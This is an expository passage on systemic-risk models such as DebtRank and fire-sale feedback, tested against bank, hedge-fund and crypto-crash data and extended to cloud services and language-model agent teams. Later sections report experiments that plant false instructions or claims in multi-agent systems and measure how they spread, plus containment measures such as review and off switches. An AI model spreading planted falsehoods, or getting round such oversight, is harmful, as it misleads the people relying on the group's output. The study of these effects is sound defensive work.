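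In the three-bank example, the revised rule continues where the original stopped. B's extra loss of 0.1 makes C lose another 0.04, which makes B lose another 0.02, and so on. B's loss converges to 0.625 and C's to 0.25, and A's DebtRank rises from 0.22 to 0.2375. The original rule never gives a larger loss than the revised one, and the two agree if there is only one path from the failed bank to each of the others. Even so, *What is the Minimal Systemic Risk in Financial Exposure Networks?* (2019) uses the original rule, partly because researchers use it more widely.

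As long as no further bank fails, the revised losses are

h = (I − Wᵀ)⁻¹ h(1),

where I is now the identity matrix and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. This works if the spectral radius of W is below 1. For the three banks it is about 0.45, the square root of 0.4 × 0.5. Above 1, losses grow from round to round until at least one bank fails, however small the shock was, provided it reaches the part of the network where losses grow. Removing the failed bank changes the matrix and may bring the spectral radius below 1 again, so an unstable network doesn't have to collapse completely.

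The difference is clear if the impact of C on B is raised to 3, which makes the spectral radius about 1.1, and A loses only 10 percent. Under the revised rule, B is wiped out and C loses 40 percent of its capital. The original rule limits the impact to 1 and lets each bank pass on losses only once, so B loses 7 percent, C loses 2 percent, and an analyst using that rule would see no sign of instability.

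Both rules may overstate the effect of small losses. A bank that has lost a fifth of its equity will usually still repay its loans in full, and its lenders may hardly mark them down. Caccioli and colleagues describe a version in which a borrower with relative loss h passes on h × exp(−α(1 − h)) instead of h. At α = 0 this is the linear rule, and as α grows it approaches a rule under which only failed banks pass on losses. In the three-bank example, A's DebtRank is 0.2375 at α = 0, about 0.16 at α = 3 and close to 0.15 for very large α. The connections are the same in each case, so more than a third of the value at α = 0 depends on how lenders respond to a borrower that is still solvent.

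Bardoscia and colleagues applied the revised linear rule to 183 listed European banks, using balance sheets from 2008 to 2013. They knew each bank's total lending and borrowing but not its counterparties, so they generated 100 plausible networks for each year. They then reduced the value of every bank's assets outside the network by 0.5 percent. Contagion multiplied the resulting losses by about three in normal periods and by about six during the crisis. These losses were 1.3 to 1.7 times those under the original rule.

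In the European study, the banks that could do the most damage were also the most vulnerable, but in the British data that Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson used, the large core banks had the stronger buffers. The two studies cover different banks, and the European one describes plausible networks rather than recorded loans, so neither pattern is a safe assumption for a new system.

### Emergency lending by the Federal Reserve

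Battiston and colleagues first tried DebtRank on the institutions that borrowed from the US Federal Reserve during the financial crisis. Their data covered the debts and stock market values of 407 institutions over 1,004 days, from August 2007 to June 2010. At the peak, the institutions owed the Fed about $1.2 trillion, and 22 of them owed $804 billion of that.

The study focused on these 22 institutions. Their loans to one another were confidential, so Battiston and colleagues used the shares they held in one another at the end of 2007 as a stand-in. The network was dense, with 58 percent of all possible edges, and almost every institution could reach any other in one or two steps. The researchers set the largest impact of one institution on another at 0.2, so each could initially survive the failure of at least five others. The 0.2 limit matched the average ratio of exposure to capital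 in Brazil, where such data were available. As an institution's stock market value fell, the researchers increased the impact of the others on it.

At the start of the crisis, the average DebtRank was 0.08, and no institution scored above 0.25. At the peak, the average was 0.52. Many institutions could each have put more than 70 percent of the network's value in distress, though each held less than 10 percent of the network's assets. The correlation between DebtRank and size was never above 0.4 and fell as the crisis deepened. Battiston and colleagues concluded that regulators should worry about banks that are "too central to fail" as well as those that are "too big to fail".

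They also applied a small shock to all 22 institutions at once. An initial loss of 10 percent grew to between 22 and 65 percent, depending on the date.

These calculations kept shareholdings and asset sizes fixed at their initial values, so the rise from 0.08 at the start to 0.52 at the peak came entirely from falling stock market values, which made the same connections more dangerous. The network's topology allowed one failure to reach everyone quickly, but it doesn't explain this increase.

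The network was also only a proxy for lending, as Battiston and colleagues stress, because a bank that owns shares in another has not necessarily lent to it. Nor could they check the DebtRank scores against actual failures of the 22 institutions. The study is therefore better evidence of what DebtRank can reveal about this kind of network than of which bank was the most dangerous in 2008.

### Falling contagion among British banks

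The Bank of England later had access to data on actual loans between banks. *The decline of solvency contagion risk* (Bardoscia, Barucca and colleagues, 2017) studied the British banking system from 2008 to 2015 with a relative of DebtRank. As in DebtRank, creditors write down loans before a borrower defaults, but the write-down depends on how likely the borrower is to default rather than directly on its percentage loss.

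According to Bardoscia's slides for a 2019 lecture, the data covered seven banks, which accounted for 80 percent of regulated lending in Britain. The data included only exposures above 10 percent of a bank's capital until 2013 and all exposures from 2014, so figures from the two periods are not strictly comparable. In a simplified stress test for 2008, which assumed that creditors recovered nothing from a failed bank, contagion could cause losses as large as the initial shock.

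By 2015, the risk from this channel had become negligible. Bardoscia, Barucca and colleagues (2017), on the Bank's staff blog, attribute almost all of the decline to banks holding more equity and having smaller exposures to one another. But in 2009–2010 and again in 2011–2012, changes in equity increased the losses from contagion even though total equity was rising or roughly stable. The distribution of equity among the banks had shifted in a way that left some important connections with less protection.

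*Measuring capital at risk with financial contagion* (Covi and Huser, 2024), a newer Bank of England study of banks and insurers, simulated 20,000 outcomes per quarter from late 2019 to early 2023. In the worst 1 percent of outcomes, losses averaged £133 billion. Contagion through direct exposures caused 0.5 percent of those losses, while hurried sales of assets caused 33 percent. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier series, because firms in this model pass on losses only after they become insolvent. But they suggest that a low DebtRank among lenders is weak evidence of safety when firms also affect one another through prices.

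### Equity, exposure and value in software

To apply DebtRank to software, an analyst must replace its three financial quantities. Equity becomes some buffer that a node can lose before it fails. Exposure becomes the amount of that buffer that another node's failure would use up, and economic value becomes a weight for each node's importance.

Lending protocols are the automated actors most like banks. A protocol's holdings of another protocol's tokens are an exposure in dollars, its reserves are a buffer, and its deposits can serve as its value. But a protocol may have hardly any reserves, in which case its depositors bear the losses directly. Dividing exposures by a reserve close to zero makes almost all of them appear large enough to make the protocol fail, so the network then needs to include depositors as nodes too.

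If a trading program's owner sets a loss limit at which the program shuts down, that limit could serve as its buffer. The relative loss h would be the share of the limit that the program has used. However, other programs usually hold no claim on it that they would have to write down. Its losses affect them through its trades, and the same loss may lead one program to sell and another to do nothing. The loss limit alone therefore can't determine the edge weights.

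For cloud services, spare capacity is a natural baseline for measuring impact. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 600. If another service fails and its users send 200 more, they use half of the spare capacity, so the impact is 0.5. But that doesn't mean half of the distress passes on. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals, the average response time is proportional to 1/(1 − u), where u is the fraction of capacity in use. Going from 600 to 800 requests doubles the response time, and going from 600 to 950 multiplies it by eight. The version of DebtRank with α above 0 fits this pattern better than the linear rule. Spare capacity also recovers when traffic falls or an operator adds machines, whereas h in DebtRank can only rise.

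Many engineering teams set an error budget, which is the amount of failure they allow a service over a period. A service that should be available 99.9 percent of the time has a budget of about 43 minutes in 30 days. If a database failure makes it unavailable for 21.6 minutes, it has used half its budget, and an analyst could again write 0.5. But its users lose 21.6 minutes of service whether the budget is 43 minutes or four hours. Using up the budget may lead the team to postpone new releases, but it doesn't stop the service from working. An error budget can help show which failures matter to a team, but it is a poor guide to how much damage spreads beyond the service.

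Tolerated delay has a clearer point of failure. If a program's requests time out after two seconds, an extra delay of one second uses half of its tolerance. But delays don't add up the way DebtRank assumes. A program that calls three services one after another waits for the sum of their delays, while a program that calls all three at once waits only for the slowest. Retries complicate this further because they add load to a service that is already slow.

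All three substitutes can be useful within one system, where engineers know how the services depend on one another, but none of them makes a DebtRank of 0.3 in one system comparable to 0.3 in another. A single number for the whole system also requires value weights. An operator might weight services by revenue, requests or the number of people affected, and the choice may change how the services rank. Banks have a similar but milder problem. Battiston and colleagues weight each bank by its share of total lending and note that other weights are possible.

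### The "no analogue of capital" objection

AI agents raise a more basic difficulty, which is that they have no counterpart to a bank's capital. Nagaraj and Lee start from the formula that risk theory uses for the way a dollar of capital offsets a dollar of loss:

ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) − m,

where X is a financial position, m is the cash added to it, and ρ is the capital still required.

Nagaraj and Lee represent an agent's different harms as a list of separate quantities. They reject any exchange rate between these harms because it would hide a value judgement inside a constant.

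Containment measures protect an agent's operator. They include human review, narrow permissions, rate limits, ways to undo an action and an off switch. How much each measure reduces risk depends on the rest of the system, so their effects can't be added up like sums of money. For example, Nagaraj and Lee define recoverability as the chance of detecting a harmful action in time multiplied by the chance of then repairing the damage. If a better undo function raises the chance of repair from 0.5 to 1, recoverability increases by 0.4 when the chance of detection is 0.8, but only by 0.1 when it is 0.2.

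Nagaraj and Lee prove that if harm is irreversible, such as the theft of a dataset, and review cannot intercept the action, no amount of spending on detection or repair will bring the risk within a strict limit. Only prevention can do so, for example by never giving the agent access to the data. They propose calculating all combinations of safeguards that would make an agent acceptable, instead of a required amount of capital.

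Missing equity is only one of the problems with applying DebtRank to automated actors. The final sum would also add quantities that have no common unit. An analyst could no longer read h as a share of a buffer either, because one irreversible action can do its full damage while most of the safeguards are still intact.

Some calculations of this kind are still possible despite the objection. DebtRank needs a scale from 0 ("unaffected") to 1 ("completely failed"), and such a scale can exist without a reserve. Xie and colleagues, for instance, track the probability that an agent has adopted an error. For a group of agents with one measurable task, such as answering a set of questions, h could be the loss in accuracy. Where agents can do several kinds of harm, an analyst could calculate a separate score for each kind, with edge weights for how one kind leads to another. Agent A might then rank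 above agent B for leaked data and below it for mistaken payments. An overall ranking would require exchange rates between the harms, and on this point Nagaraj and Lee's argument seems right.

A DebtRank calculation for agents would also leave out the main concern about them, which is that agents sharing a model can fail from a common cause. An analyst can start the calculation with several agents already in distress, but needs other evidence to estimate how likely that is.

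No published study appears to apply DebtRank to AI agents. The closest work may be *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), which places several language-model agents in simulated financial systems where each agent's actions change the conditions for the others. It found that the group could become fragile in different environments and with different agents. Such agents would be a sensible first test for DebtRank because they manage money for someone, so W can be calculated from their balance sheets.

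Developers can also check the scores by disabling one agent in a test system, or feeding it a false claim, and measuring the damage, whereas a regulator cannot check a bank's DebtRank by making the bank fail. Repeating the test for every agent would give a ranking to compare with DebtRank and with simpler measures such as degree. If degree predicted the damage equally well, DebtRank's extra assumptions about buffers and values would not be worth making.

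## Indirect links through prices and shared resources

DebtRank starts from a record of who owes what to whom, but trading programs can also seriously harm one another through prices, without any debt between them. In a fire sale, a holder under pressure sells an asset for whatever buyers will pay. The resulting fall in price causes losses that can force other holders to sell too.

### From shared assets to a network of actors

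An analyst can draw these links as a network with two layers, one for actors and one for assets. Every edge joins an actor to an asset it holds, and the edge's weight is the size of the holding.

Poledna, Martínez-Jaramillo and colleagues (2018), in *Quantification of systemic risk from overlapping portfolios in the financial system*, turn this picture into a network of actors alone. The exposure of actor i to actor j is what i would lose if j sold everything it had:

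Xᵢⱼ = Σₐ (Sⱼₐ/Nₐ) pₐ Sᵢₐ.

Here Sᵢₐ is the number of units of asset a that i holds, Nₐ is the number in existence, and pₐ is the price. The fraction Sⱼₐ/Nₐ is the assumed fall in price, so an actor that sells a tenth of all units lowers the price by a tenth.

Suppose an asset has a total value of 1,000, of which A holds 200 and B holds 100, and its price falls by the fraction of the asset that is sold. If B sells its holding, the price falls 10 percent and A loses 20. If A sells instead, the price falls 20 percent and B also loses 20. The two exposures are always equal under this assumption, but the damage usually differs because it depends on each actor's equity. If A has equity of 80 and B has equity of 25, A loses a quarter of its equity when B sells, and B loses four-fifths of its equity when A sells. DebtRank uses these fractions as its impacts.

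Poledna and colleagues applied the method to Mexican banks, using central bank records of the individual securities each bank held between 2009 and 2013. Counting only direct exposures understated systemic risk by up to 50 percent. Loans and shared assets can also reinforce each other. Caccioli describes stress tests of the Austrian banking system in which neither caused large cascades alone, but the two together did if the banks' investments were similar enough.

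The network of actors is convenient, but it does not show where the links come from. An asset with 200 holders links 19,900 pairs of actors, and all of these links depend on the number of buyers for that asset.

### A feedback loop among leveraged funds

An exposure measures how much the other holders would lose in a complete sale. Whether a loss leads to a sale depends on the response rule. Many funds borrow to invest and try to keep their leverage (assets divided by equity) at a fixed level.

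A fund might have assets of 100, equity of 20 and a fixed leverage of 5. If the price of its assets falls 2 percent, it has assets of 98 and equity of 18. Equity of 18 supports assets of only 90, so the fund sells 8 and repays some of its debt. If each unit of value sold lowers the price by 0.1 percent, the price falls a further 0.8 percent, and the fund has to sell again. Two identical funds would sell 16 between them and lower the price by 1.6 percent, and three would lower it by 2.4 percent. The table shows the sales that follow.

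| Funds | Fall in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Total fall, with the initial 2% | Final equity of each fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.03% | 3.2% | 16.9 |
| 2 | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 6.5% | 14.2 |
| 3 | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 14.3% | 9.0 |

With three funds, the price falls more in each of the first two rounds than it did the time before. If the funds' holdings stayed at 100, each fall would be 1.2 times the last. But each sale shrinks the holdings, so the falls get smaller from the third round on, and the cascade eventually stops. By then each fund has lost more than half its equity.

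The factor of 1.2 is the spectral radius of the matrix of influences among the three funds. When one fund sells 1 unit, the price drops 0.1 percent, and every fund, including the seller, has to sell another 0.4 units. The matrix is therefore three-by-three, with 0.4 in every entry. An analyst who drew edges only between different funds would leave out each fund's effect on itself, get a spectral radius of 0.8, and wrongly conclude that the shock would shrink from the start.

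The topology matters, because if one of the three funds held an unrelated asset, the spectral radius for the other two would be 0.8. The funds' rule matters just as much. With the same holdings and a leverage of 3, each entry would be 0.2 and the spectral radius 0.6. If the funds did nothing, the price would fall 2 percent and stay there. Caccioli reports the same pattern in a more general model, where banks that sell early to limit their own risk make the system less stable than banks that hold on until they are insolvent, and the more strictly they keep to their leverage target, the less stable the system becomes.

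### Quantitative funds in August 2007

Something like this probably happened in the second week of August 2007 to quantitative hedge funds, which choose their trades with computer models. Many of these funds were market-neutral, meaning they bought some shares and bet against others in equal amounts so that moves in the whole market would have little effect on them.

On Tuesday 7 and Wednesday 8 August, these funds lost heavily while the stock market moved relatively little and other kinds of hedge fund reported no major losses. The losses continued on Thursday, and on Friday much of the price movement reversed. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) cites press reports that some of the industry's most consistently profitable funds lost between 5 and 30 percent that month. A follow-up with the same main title (Khandani and Lo, 2008) reports that Highbridge's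 Statistical Opportunities fund was down 18 percent by 8 August and that a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30 percent in a week.

Their explanation is that one or more large funds closed their positions in a hurry, perhaps because they needed cash after losses on mortgage-related investments. To close its positions, a market-neutral fund sells the shares it owns and buys back the ones it has bet against. This lowers the price of the first group and raises the price of the second, so funds with similar portfolios lose on both. Some of those funds reached their loss limits or cut their borrowing, and closing their own positions moved prices further in the same direction.

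On this account, the portfolios that overlapped most with the one being closed lost the most. Khandani and Lo could not check this, because funds keep their holdings secret. They simulated a simple strategy of buying the previous day's losers and betting against its winners, and found that it also lost money that week. The partial recovery on Friday is better evidence, since losses caused by bad news about the companies would probably not have reversed so quickly. Funds that had reduced their positions missed some of that recovery.

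In the follow-up, Khandani and Lo analyzed about 805 million trades from July to September 2007. They dated the heaviest early selling to the morning of Monday 6 August, a day before the large losses. A simulated market-making strategy, which buys what others are eager to sell, lost money that week but made money before and after. They inferred that market makers began withdrawing capital on 8 August. In the three-fund example, such a withdrawal would make the price fall by more than 0.1 percent per unit sold, so the same overlap would be more dangerous.

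Khandani and Lo call their hypotheses speculative. It is also unclear how automatic the selling was. Models picked the shares, but a decision to cut a fund's risk could have come from a preset limit or a worried manager.

### Crypto liquidations in October 2025

Crypto exchanges publish many of the rules that Khandani and Lo had to guess. Most of the trading is in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. A trader can take a position many times larger than the collateral they deposit.

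Chitra (2025), in *Autodeleveraging*, gives the example of a trader who uses $1,000 of collateral to hold a position of $10,000. A 10 percent fall in the price would use up the collateral, so the exchange automatically liquidates (closes) the position after a fall of 9 percent. If the price drops 12 percent before the exchange can sell, the account is $200 short, which the exchange's insurance fund has to cover.

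When the insurance fund runs out, the exchange closes or reduces the positions of profitable traders, a last step called auto-deleveraging. Most exchanges start with the traders who have the highest profit multiplied by leverage. Auto-deleveraging links traders in a way that does not appear in measures of portfolio overlap. A trader who has bet on a falling price gains from other traders' forced sales until the exchange closes or reduces the position to cover those traders' losses.

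On 10 October 2025, the US government unexpectedly announced large tariffs on Chinese imports. According to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026), exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions within 24 hours, the largest total on record, and bitcoin fell 18 percent from its all-time high. Several exchanges exhausted their insurance funds and turned to auto-deleveraging. Chitra counts $2.1 billion of positions closed this way in 12 minutes on one of them, Hyperliquid. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) gives nearly the same figure and finds that prices fell across the exchange, not just in one coin.

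Hyperliquid runs on a blockchain that records every forced trade, so Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, could measure how strongly one liquidation led to others. The measure is

λ = k × ρ,

where k is the relative fall in price per dollar of forced sales, and ρ is the value of further forced sales per unit of relative price fall. λ is a reproduction number counted in dollars. In the first half hour of the crash, $100 million of forced sales lowered the price by about 0.33 percent, and a fall of that size triggered about $20 million of further forced sales. λ was therefore about 0.2, and it was lower before and after.

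This is far below the 1.2 of the three funds. After the crash began, $733 million in forced sales reached the market, 88 percent of them in the first 30 minutes. If λ was only 0.2, earlier forced sales on Hyperliquid did not cause most of these sales. The price fell for other reasons and hit one liquidation level after another.

The exchange's rules also kept λ low. A backstop absorbed more than 63 percent of the forced sales without passing them to the open market, including $576 million of the $641 million in the worst minute.

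Late that evening, each dollar of forced sales moved the price about 70 times as far as in the first half hour, but λ was only 0.03 because, as with the three funds, earlier forced sales had left few positions near their limits.

The estimate covers only Hyperliquid, but traders on all exchanges set the price. If liquidations on Binance lowered the price everywhere, they would look like an outside shock in Hyperliquid's data. Garcia Seuma acknowledges that λ for the whole market could be higher, so the result doesn't establish how much of the $19 billion was due to contagion.

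A crash that was still under way in early December 2026 may eventually provide a second case. *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that bitcoin fell about 10 percent in 30 minutes on the evening of 4 December, amid fears that advances at AI companies had weakened the encryption that protects cryptocurrencies. More than 500,000 traders faced liquidation, but liquidations over 24 hours totalled $3.74 billion, according to *Crypto Exchanges Liquidate $3.74 Billion in Fifth-Largest Event on Record* (EconoTimes, 2026). That is about a fifth of the October 2025 figure. The fear about encryption reached every holder at once, so it was a common cause, and only the forced sales that followed could be contagion.

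### What a public ledger shows in advance

Public blockchains are a hard test for network explanations because they provide data that is usually missing. Hyperliquid's open positions are public, and *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) notes that the exchange also publishes its liquidation rules and runs them on a system that anyone can read. An analyst can therefore estimate before a crash how much the exchange would have to sell at each price, assuming traders don't change their positions or collateral.

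Even a perfect list of this kind doesn't determine the outcome. Suppose a coin's price is 100, and the exchange would have to sell $100 million of positions when the price falls to 97, another $200 million at 96 and another $600 million at 93. Bad news lowers the price to 97. If every $100 million of sales lowers the price by 0.5, it stops at 96.5, and the exchange sells only the first $100 million. If buyers have stepped back and every $100 million lowers the price by 1.5, the same code and positions lead the exchange to sell all $900 million, and the price drops to 95.5, then to 92.5 and finally to 83.5.

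Buyers stepped back in the real crashes, as no contract obliged them to keep buying. Garcia Seuma compared seven crashes between 2022 and 2025 and found that, in every one, a given amount of selling moved the price on Binance 1.2 to 3.5 times as far as usual. On Hyperliquid, the price impact implied by traders' offers averaged three to nine times its normal level.

Past liquidations also do not show how many are coming. In the three hours before the October crash, each 1 percent fall in price led to about $10 million of forced sales on Hyperliquid's open market. In the first half hour of the crash, it led to about $59 million. A list of liquidation prices might have shown this increase in advance, but Garcia Seuma has not yet tested whether such lists predict how severe a crash will be. Simpler measures, namely the amount of leverage in the market, the price impact of selling, and the two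 combined, did not predict how far a shock would grow.

The overlap between portfolios can also change during a crash. In six of the seven crashes, prices of different coins suddenly began to move much more closely together, with an average correlation of about 0.85 to 0.9. Two traders with no coin in common may look unconnected in a two-layer network drawn on a quiet day but still lose money together in a crash.

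Researchers still can't observe much of the market. Garcia Seuma's companion paper, *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), notes that Binance no longer provides records of individual liquidations, so researchers have to infer its intraday forced sales from other data. Accounts on public exchanges aren't labeled with their owners' names either. A position that looks like a risky bet may be half of a hedge whose other half is on an exchange that publishes no data.

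Operators can also change the rules under pressure, so published code shows what will happen only as long as they don't change it. Chitra mentions earlier attacks on Hyperliquid's markets that led to emergency safeguards, and Binance paid $283 million in reimbursements after the October crash.

Public data are more useful for testing how a different rule would have worked in a past crash. Chitra compared Hyperliquid's auto-deleveraging with alternatives on the same positions and estimated that it took $45 million to $52 million more profit from winning traders than it needed to. This calculation assumes that traders would have behaved the same way under each rule, which is reasonable for 12 minutes but not for longer. By the end of November 2025, the total value of open positions on Hyperliquid had fallen by nearly half while Binance's had recovered, and some commentators blamed Hyperliquid's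 treatment of winning traders.

A public ledger can support a conditional forecast, such as "if the price reaches 96, the exchange will sell another $200 million". Whether the price reaches 96 depends on people and programs that are free to buy, sell or wait.

### Shared computing capacity and request quotas

Programs that don't trade can affect one another in much the same way through a shared resource, such as a group of servers or a quota of requests to a language model. The two layers are then the programs and the resources.

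Suppose four AI agents share a quota of 1,000 requests a minute and use 200 each. If one agent doubles its requests to 400, the total is exactly 1,000 and the provider refuses none. If it instead triples them to 600, the total is 1,200 and the provider refuses one request in six. If the refusals are random, each of the other three agents loses about 33 requests a minute, although its own usage hasn't changed.

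An asset's price reacts at least a little to most sales, but a quota has no effect until it runs out. On a quiet day, an analyst would therefore measure no influence between agents that share a quota. The operator can remove the link by reserving part of the quota for each agent, without changing which agents use which resources. If each agent has 250 requests reserved, a busy agent that sends 600 loses 350 and the others lose none.

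A failing fund hurts other holders of its assets by selling them, but a program that crashes stops sending requests and leaves more capacity for other programs. A shortage spreads only if the affected programs demand more, as they do when they repeat failed requests, or if a controller moves their work to machines that other programs are using.

Blockchains link users through shared capacity as well as shared prices. Each block has room for a limited number of transactions, and users compete for that space by offering fees. In a crash, a borrower who wants to add collateral may have to outbid programs trying to liquidate other people's loans. If the borrower can't afford the fee, the transaction arrives late and the protocol sells the collateral. Users of two unrelated protocols can harm each other in this way even if the protocols have no asset in common. An analyst who includes only assets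 in the second layer will miss this connection.

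## How errors spread among language-model agents

Language-model agents that work as a team read one another's output, so message logs show most of the network directly. Trading programs and cloud services, by contrast, often affect one another through prices and quotas without exchanging messages. But the spread of an error among agents is harder to detect than the spread of losses among funds. A fund's loss appears in its accounts, while an agent that receives a false claim may repeat it, build on it without mentioning it, dispute it or ignore it.

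### When an agent has adopted a false claim

Xie and colleagues track one false claim at a time. They count an agent as adopting the claim if its output states or implies the claim, or if its conclusion would no longer hold without it. Suppose the false claim is that a project needs version 2 of a software library. An agent adopts the claim if it writes "install version 2" or writes code that runs only on version 2. An agent that writes "the note about version 2 is wrong" has mentioned the claim without adopting it.

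The AI Village agents that spent four days looking for a contact list had adopted the claim that it existed, even if some of them never said so. Searching the logs for a phrase would miss such agents and would wrongly count agents that mentioned the claim only to reject it.

This measure is all or nothing, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss an agent that accepts a claim only in part. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) uses finer categories, recording whether each agent corrects, weakens, preserves or amplifies an error. It covers 500 runs in which models such as GPT-5.3 pass their work along a chain.

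### The condition for early growth

The linear equation that Xie and colleagues use for the early growth of an error approximates a fuller model. In each round, every agent that has adopted the claim gets one chance to persuade each agent that reads its output, and each attempt succeeds with probability β, independently of the others. With δ and sᵢ(t) as before, the full equation is

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) [1 − Πⱼ (1 − β aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t))],

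where aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j's output and 0 if it doesn't. The product is the probability that nobody persuades agent i, so the square bracket is the probability that somebody does.

Suppose an agent reads the output of two others, each with a 10 percent chance of having adopted the claim, and β is 0.5. Each of the two then has a 5 percent chance of persuading the agent, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent. Adding the two chances gives nearly the same result, 10 percent. An analyst can therefore replace the product with a sum as long as few agents have adopted the claim. The factor 1 − sᵢ(t) is then also close to 1 and can be left out.

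These two simplifications give the linear equation, in which adoption eventually grows by a factor of 1 − δ + βρ(A) per round, where ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the adjacency matrix. Adoption therefore grows only if βρ(A) exceeds δ. The ratio βρ(A)/δ is the reproduction number, because an agent keeps the claim for 1/δ rounds on average and persuades about βρ(A) others per round.

### Fitted values for four topologies

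Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ for groups of five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials per topology. They planted a random codeword in each group and counted an agent as having adopted it if the agent's output contained the exact codeword. The spectral radii in the table follow from the topologies Xie and colleagues describe.

| Topology | Spectral radius | β | δ | Share of agents with the codeword at the end |
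|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star, a hub linked both ways to four others | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Mesh, everyone reads everyone | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | 0 to 1.7, depending on the links | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |

The one-way chain has no cycles, so its spectral radius is 0 and it can never meet the condition for growth. Yet the codeword reached 92 percent of the agents, because in a group of five, agents only had to pass it on four times. The condition shows whether an error would keep growing in a long exchange, but many agent workflows are too short for that to matter.

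The condition isn't very informative for the other topologies either. An unweighted network with at least one cycle has a spectral radius of at least 1, so with δ at 0.025 or less, almost any β is enough for growth. The low values of δ are unsurprising, since the agents had no reason to remove a harmless codeword. The experiment measured how readily agents copy text, so it provides little evidence of how well they detect falsehoods.

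The fitted curves were typically within 3 to 7 percentage points of the measured ones. But each fit used two adjustable numbers to match four points, and β varied with the topology, which a fixed response rule would not explain. When Xie and colleagues applied the model to logs of agents that had received false instructions, the typical error rose to about 17 percentage points.

Groups with the same topology can also differ widely in these logs. Xie and colleagues arranged agents in a star in both CrewAI and LangGraph, two software frameworks for building teams of agents. The false instruction ended up in the final result in 42 percent of the CrewAI runs and almost all of the LangGraph runs, and the fitted β was 0.22 for CrewAI and 0.47 for LangGraph.

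In a further test, Xie and colleagues kept the topology fixed and added a filter that splits each message into separate claims, checks them, and returns contradicted claims to the sender. In a LangGraph star of four agents, the strictest version reduced the final share of agents with the error from 80 to 4 percent and the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.04. The condition predicts growth in both cases, but at 65 percent per round without the filter and 7 percent with it. Over a few rounds, the speed of growth mattered more than whether the group was above the threshold.

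### Errors that start at a hub

In a star network, a central agent, often called a manager or supervisor, gives tasks to workers and collects their results. Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice about a data source in the instructions of either the central agent or one worker.

| Framework | Infection rate, error starts at the hub | Infection rate, error starts at a worker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
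| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% | 6.3 |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% | 10.3 |

They attribute this difference to topology, because an error at a worker has to pass through the hub to reach anyone else. Their model predicts the direction of the difference but underestimates its size. For a hub with three workers, the linear equation predicts that an error starting at the hub will eventually be about 1.7 times (the square root of 3) as widespread as one starting at a worker, but the measured ratios are much larger.

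The agents' roles probably explain part of the gap. Workers are supposed to follow the hub's instructions, but the hub can question or discard what a worker reports. In LangGraph, the hub also decides which worker acts next, so a worker with the error may never be called. The low rates fit this explanation. One agent is 25 percent of a group of four, so if the rates are average shares of agents, even the worker that received the false notice often didn't adopt it in its output. A model that uses the same β for every link can't represent these differences.

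### Exposure, spreading and correction

Xie and colleagues' model doesn't distinguish an agent that has never seen a claim from one that has seen and rejected it. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) uses four states, which an analyst can identify from message logs.

- An unexposed agent has neither the claim nor a correction of it in its context.
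- An exposed agent has received the claim but has not yet used or repeated it.
- A spreading agent states the claim, relies on it or passes it on as true.
- A corrected agent rejects the claim and still has the evidence against it.

An agent exposed to a false claim either starts spreading it or rejects it. An agent that spreads the claim can be corrected later, and an unexposed agent can check the facts before the claim reaches it. A corrected agent becomes unexposed again if it loses the correction, for example because older messages no longer fit in its context.

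In the simplest version, all agents are equally easy to convince. Let q be the chance that exposing an agent to the claim turns it into a spreader, and let τ be the average number of times a spreading agent exposes each neighbour before it is corrected. The reproduction number is then

R = qτρ(A).

If every agent has k neighbours, ρ(A) equals k. With q = 1/3, τ = 0.12 and 20 neighbours, a spreading agent causes 20 × 0.12 = 2.4 exposures. A third of them succeed, so R is 0.8. With 30 neighbours, R is 1.2. Checking facts beforehand or rejecting a claim on arrival lowers q, and correcting a spreading agent sooner lowers τ.

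This calculation assumes that each new link adds exposure. Niu and colleagues also consider senders that divide a fixed total budget b equally among their neighbours. An agent with k neighbours then exposes each of them b/k times, and R is q × k × b/k, or qb. Niu and colleagues prove that R equals qb on every topology, including very unequal ones, provided that every agent can send to at least one other and all are equally easy to convince. The proof uses a matrix in which each sender's shares add up to 1. The spectral radius of such a matrix is 1, however many links the network has.

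So whether extra links make a group less safe depends on how its agents communicate. If an agent posts to a channel that everyone reads, each extra reader adds exposure, so the first assumption fits. If it can send only a limited number of private messages, the second fits better. Attention can also be limited. If every agent divides a fixed amount of attention among the agents it reads, each reader's shares add up to 1, so the spectral radius is again independent of the number of links. The fitted β was 0.92 in the chain, where each agent had at most one source, and 0.37 in the mesh, where each had four. This drop is between what constant exposure per link and a fully divided budget would produce.

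### A group of 32 agents

More links also help agents by letting them compare more answers. Niu and colleagues give the example of 32 agents that are each right 65 percent of the time. Each agent takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours' answers, and the goal is for that vote to be right at least 90 percent of the time. If the agents' errors are independent, a vote of 15 answers is right 88.7 percent of the time and a vote of 17 is right 90.1 percent of the time. A vote of 16 is no more accurate than a vote of 15, because ties are broken at random. Each agent therefore needs at least 16 neighbours, whose answers and its own make 17.

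With fixed exposure per link and τ = 0.12, the risk of spreading errors sets an upper limit on the number of neighbours.

| Chance q that an exposure succeeds | Neighbours per agent that keep R below 1 | Neighbours per agent that meet both requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | any number | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | up to 24 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | up to 12 | none |

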